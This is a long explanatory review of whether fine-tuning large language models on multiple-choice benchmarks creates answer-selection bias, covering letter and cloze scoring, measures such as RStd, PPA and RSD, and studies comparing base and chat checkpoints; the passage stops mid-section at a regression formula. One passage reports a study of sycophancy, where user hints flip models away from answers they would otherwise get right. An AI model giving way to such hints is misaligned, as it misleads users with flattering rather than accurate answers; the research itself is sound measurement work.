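# Does fine-tuning on a benchmark induce answer-selection bias that the pretrained base model lacks?

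## The question and how answer-selection bias is measured

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of general text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, and the base checkpoint is the one saved at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the base checkpoint further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The resulting fine-tuned checkpoint has the same design but somewhat different parameters.

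Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key. Many are multiple-choice tests. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Answer-selection bias is any tendency to choose an option for a reason other than its being correct. A biased model may get a question right because it tends to choose the letter C, or the longest option, and that option happens to be correct.

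Teams often fine-tune a model on a benchmark's training split or on questions made the same way, and sometimes, deliberately or not, on the test items themselves. Scores usually rise after this benchmark-specific training, but it is less clear whether answer-selection bias also rises or was already present in the base checkpoint. Cleaner training data should prevent the bias if fine-tuning causes it, but if it comes from pretraining, the benchmark's scores are suspect for every model, fine-tuned or not.

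### How a checkpoint takes a multiple-choice test

A base checkpoint is trained to continue text, not specifically to answer exam questions, so the evaluator writes each item as text whose natural continuation is the answer. There are two common ways to do this. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, shows both using a school science question about what Earth's core mostly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

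In letter scoring the prompt contains the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token and takes the largest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(\ell\mid q,o_1,\dots,o_4)$$

where $q$ is the question and $o_1,\dots,o_4$ are the options in order.

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no list of options. The evaluator measures how probable each answer text, such as "iron" or "basalt", is as the continuation. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, long answers tend to score lower. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing the answer's probability with its probability when no question precedes it, $\ln\left[P(a_i\mid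 q)/P(a_i\mid u)\right]$, where $u$ is the bare word "Answer:". Gu and colleagues call cloze scoring unnatural but keep it in their standard because smaller base models cannot yet use the lettered list.

Part of what those models lack is symbol binding, the ability to connect an option's content with the letter that labels it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this skill in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, and it has little to do with knowing the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates it with a question about the colour of corn, preceded by the statement that corn is yellow. The model has to settle on "yellow" and then map it to the letter A, and it can fail at either step. In one of Robinson and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 answered A when A was pizza, and still answered A after the options were swapped and A was French beans.

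The scoring method can change how much difference fine-tuning appears to make. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-3's weights to follow instructions, on the science questions of OpenBookQA. InstructGPT scored 1 point higher than GPT-3 under the best version of cloze scoring (58.4% versus 57.4%) and 36 points higher under letter scoring (77.4% versus 41.4%).

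Cloze scoring also hides some kinds of bias. The options have no letters or order, so a preference for C or for the last position cannot affect the answer. The model also never sees the options together, so it cannot pick the odd one out. A preference for certain wordings can still affect the answer.

### Three habits under one name

One such bias is option preference, a model's tendency to choose a particular letter or list position regardless of the answer there. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call this "selection bias" and found it in both pretrained and chat models.

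Fine-tuning could produce answer-selection bias when the training target is only the right letter, so that the loss on each example is $-\log P(\text{right letter}\mid\text{prompt})$. Suppose that C is the keyed answer to 28% of the training questions and each other letter to 24%. On a question the model cannot answer, the probabilities that minimise the expected loss are those frequencies. Letter scoring picks the most probable letter, so in this idealised case a four-point imbalance in the training data leads the model to choose C on every question it cannot answer. Real models are less regular, and Zheng and colleagues saw no consistent pattern of bias even among models of different sizes that shared their training data.

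A model can also answer from cues in the options alone, which are surface features that predict the answer marked correct without the intended reasoning. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) separate cues within a single option from cues that depend on the whole set. For example, an option containing "always" might look suspicious by itself, while an even number looks suspicious only next to three odd ones. To tell the two kinds apart, they show a model one option at a time and ask whether that option is correct, so the model can't use cues that depend on the other options.

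A model may also follow a surface relation between question and option, such as choosing the option that repeats most of the question's words. A test that shows the model only the question or only the options cannot detect this habit. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case from SNLI, a dataset in which each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neither. They arranged the nine combinations so that no code word alone favoured any label. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence, but a single code word does not help a model that sees only one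 sentence.

A milder version also appears in the real data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a human reader. A test that withholds part of the input can therefore fail to detect cues that are still in the dataset.

Fine-tuning can weaken one of these habits while strengthening another. For example, a model that chooses A when it doesn't know the answer may learn to choose the longest option instead. Its option preference has then decreased and its reliance on cues has increased, so whether its "bias" went up or down depends on which is measured.

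### Measures of option preference

The simplest measure counts how often the model gives each letter. Zheng and colleagues point out the trouble with it, which is that the key itself may be uneven. They use recalls. The recall of a letter, $r_i$, is the share of the questions keyed to that letter which the model gets right. The measure is the standard deviation of the recalls, RStd for short, which Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, write out as

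$$\text{RStd}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

with $n$ letters and $\bar r$ the average recall. Zero means that the model does equally well wherever the right answer stands.

Zheng and colleagues used RStd to test whether models favor certain option letters or certain positions. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points by default and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of that model's preference therefore came from the letters, but some other models kept a good deal of their preference without them.

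The answer-moving test is more direct. The evaluator rearranges the options so that every right answer sits at A, scores the model, and then does the same for B, C and D. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, condense the results into an average shift,

$$\mu_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_0\right|$$

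where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original test, $\text{Acc}_i$ is accuracy with every right answer at letter $i$, and $K$ is the number of options.

A third measure ignores the key. Four options can stand in $4!=24$ orders. Robinson and colleagues put a question to the model in every order, note which answer text it picks each time, and take the share of orders that went to the most frequent pick. They call this the proportion of plurality agreement, or PPA. For a dataset $D$, in Xue and colleagues' notation slightly tidied,

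$$\text{PPA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\frac{\max_k\,\#\{\text{orders in which the model picks text }o_k\}}{K!}$$

A model that always answers A has a PPA of $1/K$, the minimum. A model that answers every question wrong but picks the same wrong text in every ordering of the options scores 100%, so PPA measures consistency, not knowledge.

If a model always answers half the questions on a four-option test correctly and picks A on the rest, it scores 62.5% when the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, because A is right for a quarter of the remaining questions. It scores 100% when every right answer is moved to A, and 50% when they are all moved to B, C or D. The average shift from 62.5% is $(37.5+12.5+12.5+12.5)/4=18.75$ points. A second model, which picks evenly at random on the remaining questions, scores 62.5% on average wherever the right answers are placed. A third model,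 which picks the longest option on those questions, gets the same result as the second in the answer-moving test if the longest option is right a quarter of the time and appears equally often at each letter.

| On the half it does not know, the model | Accuracy | All right answers at A | All at B, C or D | Average shift | RStd | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers A | 62.5% | 100% | 50% | 18.75 | 21.7 | 62.5% |
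| guesses evenly, afresh each time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 | about 68% |
| picks the longest option | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row shows that a model can rely entirely on a cue whenever it is stuck and still get a perfect result on all three measures of option preference, because the cue stays with the answer text. The guesser's PPA is slightly above 62.5% only because some option comes out ahead by chance in 24 random draws.

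Even for option preference, the measures can disagree. Guda and colleagues object that RStd uses only the order in which the dataset lists the options. A model that answered A on every hard mathematics question and D on every hard history question could have fairly even recalls overall, although its answers depended on the letters. PPA would detect this dependence. The fluctuation rate, which takes less computation, is how often the chosen text changes when the options are reversed once. It misses some obvious biases, such as a model always answering C when there are five options, because reversing them leaves the middle option in place.

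The average shift can also fall after fine-tuning only because the model learned more answers, even if its bias on the remaining questions is unchanged. If a model chooses the correct answer wherever it is placed on a share $k$ of a balanced four-option test, and answers A on everything else, its average shift is $0.375(1-k)$. That is 18.75 points at $k=0.5$ and 7.5 points at $k=0.8$, although the model answers A on every remaining question in both cases. RStd shrinks in the same proportion. It helps to look separately at the questions that both checkpoints get wrong.

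### Measuring reliance on the options alone

The usual measure for cues in the options is choices-only accuracy, the share of items a model gets right when given the options without the question. It is compared with chance ($1/n$ for $n$ options) or, if higher, the score from always giving the most frequent letter in the key. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger use the ordinary lettered prompt with the question line removed. The equivalent under cloze scoring is to rank the answer texts by their probability without the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) calls this an answer-only baseline. The $P(a_i\mid u)$ correction divides by nearly the same probability, so cloze scoring with that correction already removes part of the model's bias toward particular answers.

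A closely related measure for visual benchmarks is the blind score, which is a model's score when it is given the question and options but not the image or video.

A choices-only score above chance does not always indicate a problem. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the written reasoning of models that were given only the options. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But models also eliminated options that were plainly false (spiders do not eat grass), or guessed the missing question and answered it. The test is meant to reward these skills. For a prompted model, choices-only accuracy is therefore better read as an upper bound on its use of shallow cues when it sees only the options.

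Researchers can also fine-tune a model on the options alone and then score it on options alone. This measures a different quantity, which is a property of the benchmark. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained score as a lower bound on how much of a benchmark is solvable without the question, since a stronger classifier might solve more.

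### The comparison that would answer the question

Comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning is not enough to measure answer-selection bias. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 62.5% to 75% for the model that has the facts to answer half of the test and picks A on the rest. It could have learned enough facts to answer two thirds of the questions while still picking A on the others. The average shift would then be 12.5 points, and choices-only accuracy would stay at 25%, assuming the model can do nothing else without the question. Or it could have learned no facts, only that the longest option in this benchmark is right half the time. The shift would then be zero, and choices-only accuracy would be 50%.

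A model's score may also rise for other reasons. The model may have seen the test items in training (contamination), or it may have got better at taking the test, for instance at symbol binding, without learning new knowledge or new cues (format learning). The effect of format learning can be large enough that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as a general confounder in comparisons between models.

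A usable comparison tests a base checkpoint and its own fine-tuned descendant on the same items, with the same scoring. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark that C looks right, draws the model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. Base and instruction-tuned checkpoints receive byte-identical prompts, so only the weights differ, and each prompt with a hint is paired with the same prompt without it. In four of five model families, the base checkpoint flipped less than 5% as many answers as its tuned version. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose base checkpoint flipped more answers than its tuned version. That checkpoint is only roughly a base model, because its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter pretraining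 data and to write some of it. This may explain the exception, though Gupta and colleagues cannot test that.

Their totals also show how easily the baseline can mislead. A flip counts only if the model was right without the hint, so a base checkpoint that handles lettered prompts poorly has fewer right answers to lose and fewer chances to flip. Choices-only accuracy has a similar problem, because a base checkpoint that scores 25% may lack the bias or may not have understood the prompt. Worked examples in the prompt help, as does scoring unusable replies fairly. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger give an invalid answer 0.25, the value of a random guess, because marking it wrong would penalize the model for an odd prompt.

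Measuring the bias also requires scoring both checkpoints on both the full item and the partial one. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, do this for a video model, scoring it with and without the video, before and after fine-tuning. If the blind score, without the video, rises nearly as much as the score with it, much of what the model learned in fine-tuning did not require the video. In a related audit, they subtract a text model's blind score before fine-tuning from its blind score afterward, which separates what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned from the benchmark.

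The last requirement is a control, which is a second model fine-tuned from the same base checkpoint, for as long and in the same format, on questions that lack the suspected cue. For example, the answer letters could be balanced or the options rewritten to equal length. Let $B$ be any of the bias measures. Then $B_{\text{benchmark}}-B_{\text{base}}$ shows whether the bias grew during fine-tuning, and $B_{\text{benchmark}}-B_{\text{control}}$ shows whether the benchmark's own regularities made it grow. Without the control, a model that only learned to read the format could be mistaken for one that learned to exploit the cue. Researchers who delete suspicious questions and score again also need a comparison, because the deletion changes the test as well as the cue. Brown and colleagues therefore compare each such deletion with the random removal of the same number of questions.

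### Why a learnable cue may go unused

If a model fine-tuned on the options alone does very well, the options contain a cue that a network can learn. But even this design doesn't establish that the fine-tuned checkpoint people actually use relies on that cue, because that checkpoint also saw the questions and may have learned to answer them.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it, so its success is evidence about the data. Deleting the question from the full-input model's input is also inconclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may have been ignoring the question, or it may be behaving oddly on a kind of input it never saw in training. The paper instead replaces part of the input with the corresponding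 part of an unrelated item, which should change the model's answer if it attends to that part. By this test, GPT-3 became less attentive as it received more worked examples, even though its accuracy rose.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model follows a known cue when the cue points to the wrong label. On SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy. They took items that such a model, or a simple word-counting one, got right, kept the hypothesis with its cue, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the cue would keep the old label and be wrong. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on full pairs got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten items right in five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% in the sixth, from neutral to entailment.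 So the model mostly used the premise, though the cue, or something else, still affected its answers in the sixth kind.

Tests of this kind need items in which the cue does not point to the right answer. Researchers can write new items, as Srikanth and Rudinger did in effect, or edit a single feature of an existing one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does the latter for models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the run and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. An equivalent test for a multiple-choice item would be to lengthen a wrong option without changing its meaning, give the full question to both the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, and see which of them shifts toward the longer option.

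## Option preferences in base models and in their released chat versions

Older base models already preferred some answer options before any fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA 30B, which Meta had pretrained but not fine-tuned, 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers at each letter. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. It scored 53.1% on the ordinary test, 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D. With every right answer at A, it outscored gpt-3.5-turbo, which got 65.3%.

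Much of the early evidence on whether later training makes the preference stronger or weaker comes from comparing base models with their chat versions, which companies often release together. Chat versions have usually gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies. Many have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards replies that people rate highly.

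### Llama 2 with and without option letters

Zheng and colleagues tested whether gpt-3.5-turbo prefers certain option letters or certain places in the list. They shuffled the letters to separate each one from its usual place, and then removed them so that any remaining preference had to be for place. The model's preference came mostly from the letters, both on MMLU and on the school science questions of ARC. On ARC, its RStd was 3.3 points by default, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 with no letters. Asking the model to reason step by step did not reduce the RStd (3.4), nor did telling it to consider the options without bias (3.9).

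For Llama 2 and the other open models, Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters from the prompt but kept the options, then compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, corrected for length. The table shows the results on MMLU. It includes Vicuna v1.5, a separate chat model that an academic group made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. For the last column, Zheng and colleagues rotated the options so that each answer text took each letter once, and averaged the model's probabilities over the four rotations.

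| Model | RStd, no examples | RStd, five examples | RStd, letters removed | Accuracy | Accuracy over rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 23.0 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 35.8% | 46.6% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 13.5 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 10.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B base | 7.5 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 14.3 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 52.1% | 55.4% |
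| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 8.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama 2 70B base | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 12.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 59.4% | 62.1% |

*The last three columns are for prompts without examples.*

The chat version had a weaker option preference than its base model at 7B, and a stronger one at 13B and 70B. The same was true on ARC. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the chat version had the weaker preference at all three sizes when the prompt contained no examples.

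Accuracy differences don't explain the increases in RStd, although RStd does fall as a model learns more answers. At 13B, the two versions are about equally accurate, yet RStd is nearly twice as high in the chat version. At 70B, the chat version is 4.6 points less accurate. For an idealised model that reliably answers some questions correctly and applies a fixed option preference to the rest, that loss would raise RStd from 4.1 to about 4.6, but the chat version's RStd is 12.8.

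In the 13B rows, the kind of preference also seems to have changed. Removing the letters from the base model's prompt slightly raised its RStd, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled out, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. Removing them from the chat model's prompt eliminated most of the imbalance, so its preference was mainly for letters rather than positions. However, the scoring method changed along with the prompt and may account for some of these differences.

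Vicuna and Llama 2 13B chat come from the same base checkpoint, but one has an RStd of 8.2 and the other 14.3, so chat training evidently has no single effect on the strength of option preference. It can also change which letter a model prefers. The base version of Falcon 40B scored best on MMLU when every correct answer was placed at C (64.8%), while its instruction-tuned version scored best when they were all at D (69.1%).

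At 7B, much of the chat version's lead over the base model comes from its weaker preference for certain letters. The lead is 10.0 points on the ordinary test but 2.7 points after averaging over rotations of the answer options. On ARC, it shrinks from 20.5 points to 3.9. The base model already had most of the knowledge, but its letter preference lowered its score.

### Label bias across 279 tasks

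Results from three benchmarks and a handful of model families give only limited support for a general claim. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. They call the tendency to give one answer regardless of the input "label bias". This includes option preference, but most of their tasks have labels with a meaning, such as "yes" and "no" or "positive" and "negative".

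Their main measure is the relative standard deviation, or RSD. It is nearly the same as RStd divided by accuracy:

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(\text{acc}_i-\text{acc})^2}$$

where $Y$ is the set of labels, $\text{acc}_i$ is accuracy on the items whose right answer is label $i$, and $\text{acc}$ is accuracy on all items. On a balanced task with two labels, a model that always says "yes" gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, which gives an RSD of $0.5/0.5=1$. With four labels the same behaviour gives 1.73.

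With no examples or two examples in the prompt, the base models had an average RSD of around 0.9. Since 197 of the 279 tasks have two labels, this is close to what a model would get by giving the same answer to nearly everything. The instruction-tuned models had lower RSDs, but all were still at 0.6 or more. Eight examples brought RSD down to around 0.4, and adding more did little. In a separate analysis with eight examples, the base version of Llama 2 7B still had an RSD of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for its chat version. The base version of Mistral 7B almost matched its chat version, with an RSD of 0.43 compared with 0.39.

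Some of the difference between base and tuned models arises because RSD divides the spread by accuracy. A spread of 15 points gives an RSD of 0.30 at 50% accuracy but 0.20 at 75%, so a model that became more accurate while keeping the same gaps between labels would look less biased.

Reif and Schwartz also report a second measure, which gives the opposite result. BiasScore takes the average probability $\hat p(y)$ that the model gives to each label, with an adjustment for how often each label is the right answer, and asks how far these averages are from equal:

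$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac12\sum_{y\in Y}\left|\hat p(y)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

With eight examples, BiasScore was higher for the chat version than for the base version of Llama 2 7B (0.141 vs. 0.077), Llama 2 13B (0.134 vs. 0.088), and Mistral 7B (0.085 vs. 0.064).

BiasScore and RSD can disagree about which model is more biased without either being wrong. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 on every item. Its BiasScore is 0.02, but it answers "yes" every time, so its RSD is 1. Suppose the tuned model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.95 when "yes" is right and 0.35 when "no" is right, and correctly answers all of the "yes" items and 70% of the "no" items. Its BiasScore is 0.15 and its RSD is 0.18. The tuned model leans further towards "yes" on average, but its answers depend on the question. RSD is more relevant here because a benchmark score depends on the answers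 a model gives. BiasScore still shows a remaining lean that could decide the answer on harder items.

Only 18 of the 279 tasks have interchangeable labels such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3, and only those bear directly on option preference. In most settings the models were less biased on these tasks than on the whole collection, but instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples in the prompt were often more biased on them. This fits the mixed results from Llama 2, in which tuning removes the most extreme one-sidedness but the remaining bias can be a preference for a letter.

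### Cognitive biases and survey wording

This seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which found that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify bias. But that paper measured other biases, three that psychologists had first described in people.

The decoy effect is a shift towards one of two options when a third option that is clearly worse than it is added. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble worth more on average. For example, someone may prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the ratio of probabilities is the same in both pairs. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Each bias score is the target option's share of choices with the biasing element present, minus its share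 without it.

On the certainty effect, GPT-3 ("DaVinci") scored 0.00, while two tuned successors from OpenAI scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 and its instruction-tuned version 0.29. Google's T5 scored 0.09 and the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 0.17, but this difference was not statistically significant. The belief scores rose with tuning in every family. In T5, for instance, the score for invalid arguments rose from 0.03 to 0.39. The decoy results were less consistent. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the target was the cheaper product and −0.18 when it was the more expensive one.

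A model can have an extreme option preference and still score near zero on these tests, because Itzhak and colleagues presented the decoy and certainty options in every possible order. A model that always picks the last option would pick the target half the time with two options and a third of the time with a decoy added, so its decoy score would be $1/3-1/2=-0.17$. DaVinci's two decoy scores were −0.15 and −0.17, and Itzhak and colleagues report that it picked the last option almost every time. The certainty test has two options in both conditions, so a model that always picks the last option would score exactly 0, as DaVinci did.

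DaVinci's low scores do not show that it lacked answer-selection bias, because the content of the options affected its answers so little that a content-based bias could hardly appear. For example, a decoy can't mislead a model through its price if prices don't affect the model's answers. Instruction tuning may have produced the human-like biases partly by making the models respond to the options' content.

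When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated multiple-choice examples in the prompt to show the format, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version without examples. This result supports this reading, but the other base models' scores stayed low, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

In a follow-up experiment on where such biases come from, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each fine-tuned on their own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds each time. The researchers scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base checkpoint had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. From this they infer that pretraining is the main source of the biases, and that tuning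 brings out and modifies what is already latent. The base checkpoints themselves scored close to zero on the three biases for which the paper compares them with their original tuned versions. Tuning did not always move scores towards the human pattern. For example, OLMo's score on belief bias for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, altered opinion-poll questions in ways known to sway people, such as adding "Wouldn't you agree" or dropping the middle option from a scale. The base versions of Llama 2 were more likely to change their answers than the chat versions, except when the middle option was dropped. With typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly read past, the chat version changed more in 23 of the 29 settings where both versions changed significantly.

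Most of these alterations change the wording, and the questions have no right answer, so a changed answer isn't a mistake. One alteration comes close to testing option preference. Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the order of the options in 271 questions and compared how often a model chose the first option with how often it chose the same text when it came last. But this test can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position, because the text also moves from A to the last letter.

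### Newer models and longer reasoning

None of these comparisons includes a model newer than early 2024. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the answer-moving test on MMLU with newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the letters where the right answers were placed.

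| Model (reasoning mode off) | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

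*Gaps in percentage points.*

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend is weak for direct answers, where Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 figures, the gap is 7.1 points for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 13.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. DeepSeek-V4, at 8.1, is therefore not clearly better than a base model three years older, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

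Prompting the model to write out its reasoning with "Let's think step by step" had a clearer effect. It narrowed the gap for most models, in most cases to under four points. Such a prompt hardly helped gpt-3.5-turbo in earlier work, but that result no longer holds in general.

Examples in the prompt are less dependable. With five direct-answer examples from a published set, Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose from 15.3 points to 56.9. Li and colleagues note that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly distributed across the letters. GPT-5.2's gap with step-by-step prompting also varied by language, from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese.

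The gap shrank further when Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V3.2, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They call such models nearly immune. But *More Thinking, More Bias* (May 2026) finds that within a given reasoning model, position bias on a question grows with the length of the reasoning. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the paper, *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias*, DeepSeek-R1's position bias score is 0.019 overall and 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

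The two findings are compatible. A model can be almost unbiased on average because it gets most questions right, and still favor certain positions on questions it finds hard. Hard questions tend to produce long reasoning and leave more room for guessing, so a correlation between bias and reasoning length doesn't by itself show that the reasoning causes the bias. In a more direct test in the paper, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched to options in its preferred positions in 32% of cases when it continued from later points in its own reasoning, compared with 16% from early points.

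Reasoning also does not consistently remove bias outside tests with a right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters chose between economic options. A step-by-step prompt increased the estimated position bias in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared cognitive biases in reasoning models and matched non-reasoning models from four families and found no reliable difference in size. Its models also tended to deviate in the opposite direction from people, unlike most of the tuned models in Itzhak and colleagues' 2023 study.

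### What a released pair cannot separate

None of the 2026 position-bias results compares a base checkpoint with its own chat version under matched conditions, so the main evidence for that comparison still comes from Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. Even perfect data on such pairs would not show whether fine-tuning on a benchmark induces answer-selection bias.

Part of the difficulty is that chat training mixes conversations, exercises and human ratings, any of which could shift a letter preference. Llama 2 13B chat is more biased than its base model, but the cause might be an uneven answer key somewhere in the training data, RLHF, or just an unfamiliar prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave all the open models the same plain text and read off the next letter. This treated the models equally, but Llama 2 chat had learned to answer inside a dialogue format.

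Often nobody outside the company that trained a model knows what the training contained. Itzhak and colleagues name this as a limitation of their 2023 comparison. Flan-T5 was tuned on language-processing tasks, and OpenAI's models, as far as is known, were tuned on assistant-style exchanges. Mistral's developers had not said which public instruction datasets they used. OpenAI's tuned models may also differ from DaVinci in ways other than tuning.

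Chat training data can also include the benchmark. Meta began the instruction tuning of Llama 2 chat with the Flan collection, and about a fifth of Flan comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, the source of all 279 tasks in Reif and Schwartz's study. Reif and Schwartz warn that contamination probably affects their results for the two Llama 2 chat models. Part of the improvement in RSD may therefore come from training on the benchmark's tasks, and part from learning to follow instructions in general.

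Reif and Schwartz ran one experiment that isolates training on a task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B separately for each task, on 16 of its examples for five epochs (passes through the data). They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy rose considerably and RSD fell in every setting, though RSD stayed fairly high, while BiasScore went up. Task-specific training therefore reduced label bias as measured by RSD, which tracks the models' actual answers. But 16 examples are far fewer than a benchmark's training split, and most of the tasks were not lettered multiple choice. They also didn't train a control model on unrelated questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the format.

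## Learning the multiple-choice format in 56 base models

The best evidence on how much format learning can raise a score comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They fine-tuned 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU, then tested the models on MMLU.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know why newer base models beat older ones that had used just as much computing power in pretraining. They weren't studying answer-selection bias. They suspected the cause was "training on the test task", their term for using any knowledge about a test's tasks to decide what a model trains on. Adding exam-style questions to the pretraining text counts, and so does choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. A model can train on the test task without seeing a test item. The researchers regard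 the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

### The newer models' lead

They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time begin to mention such practices. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and then fitted this regression:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

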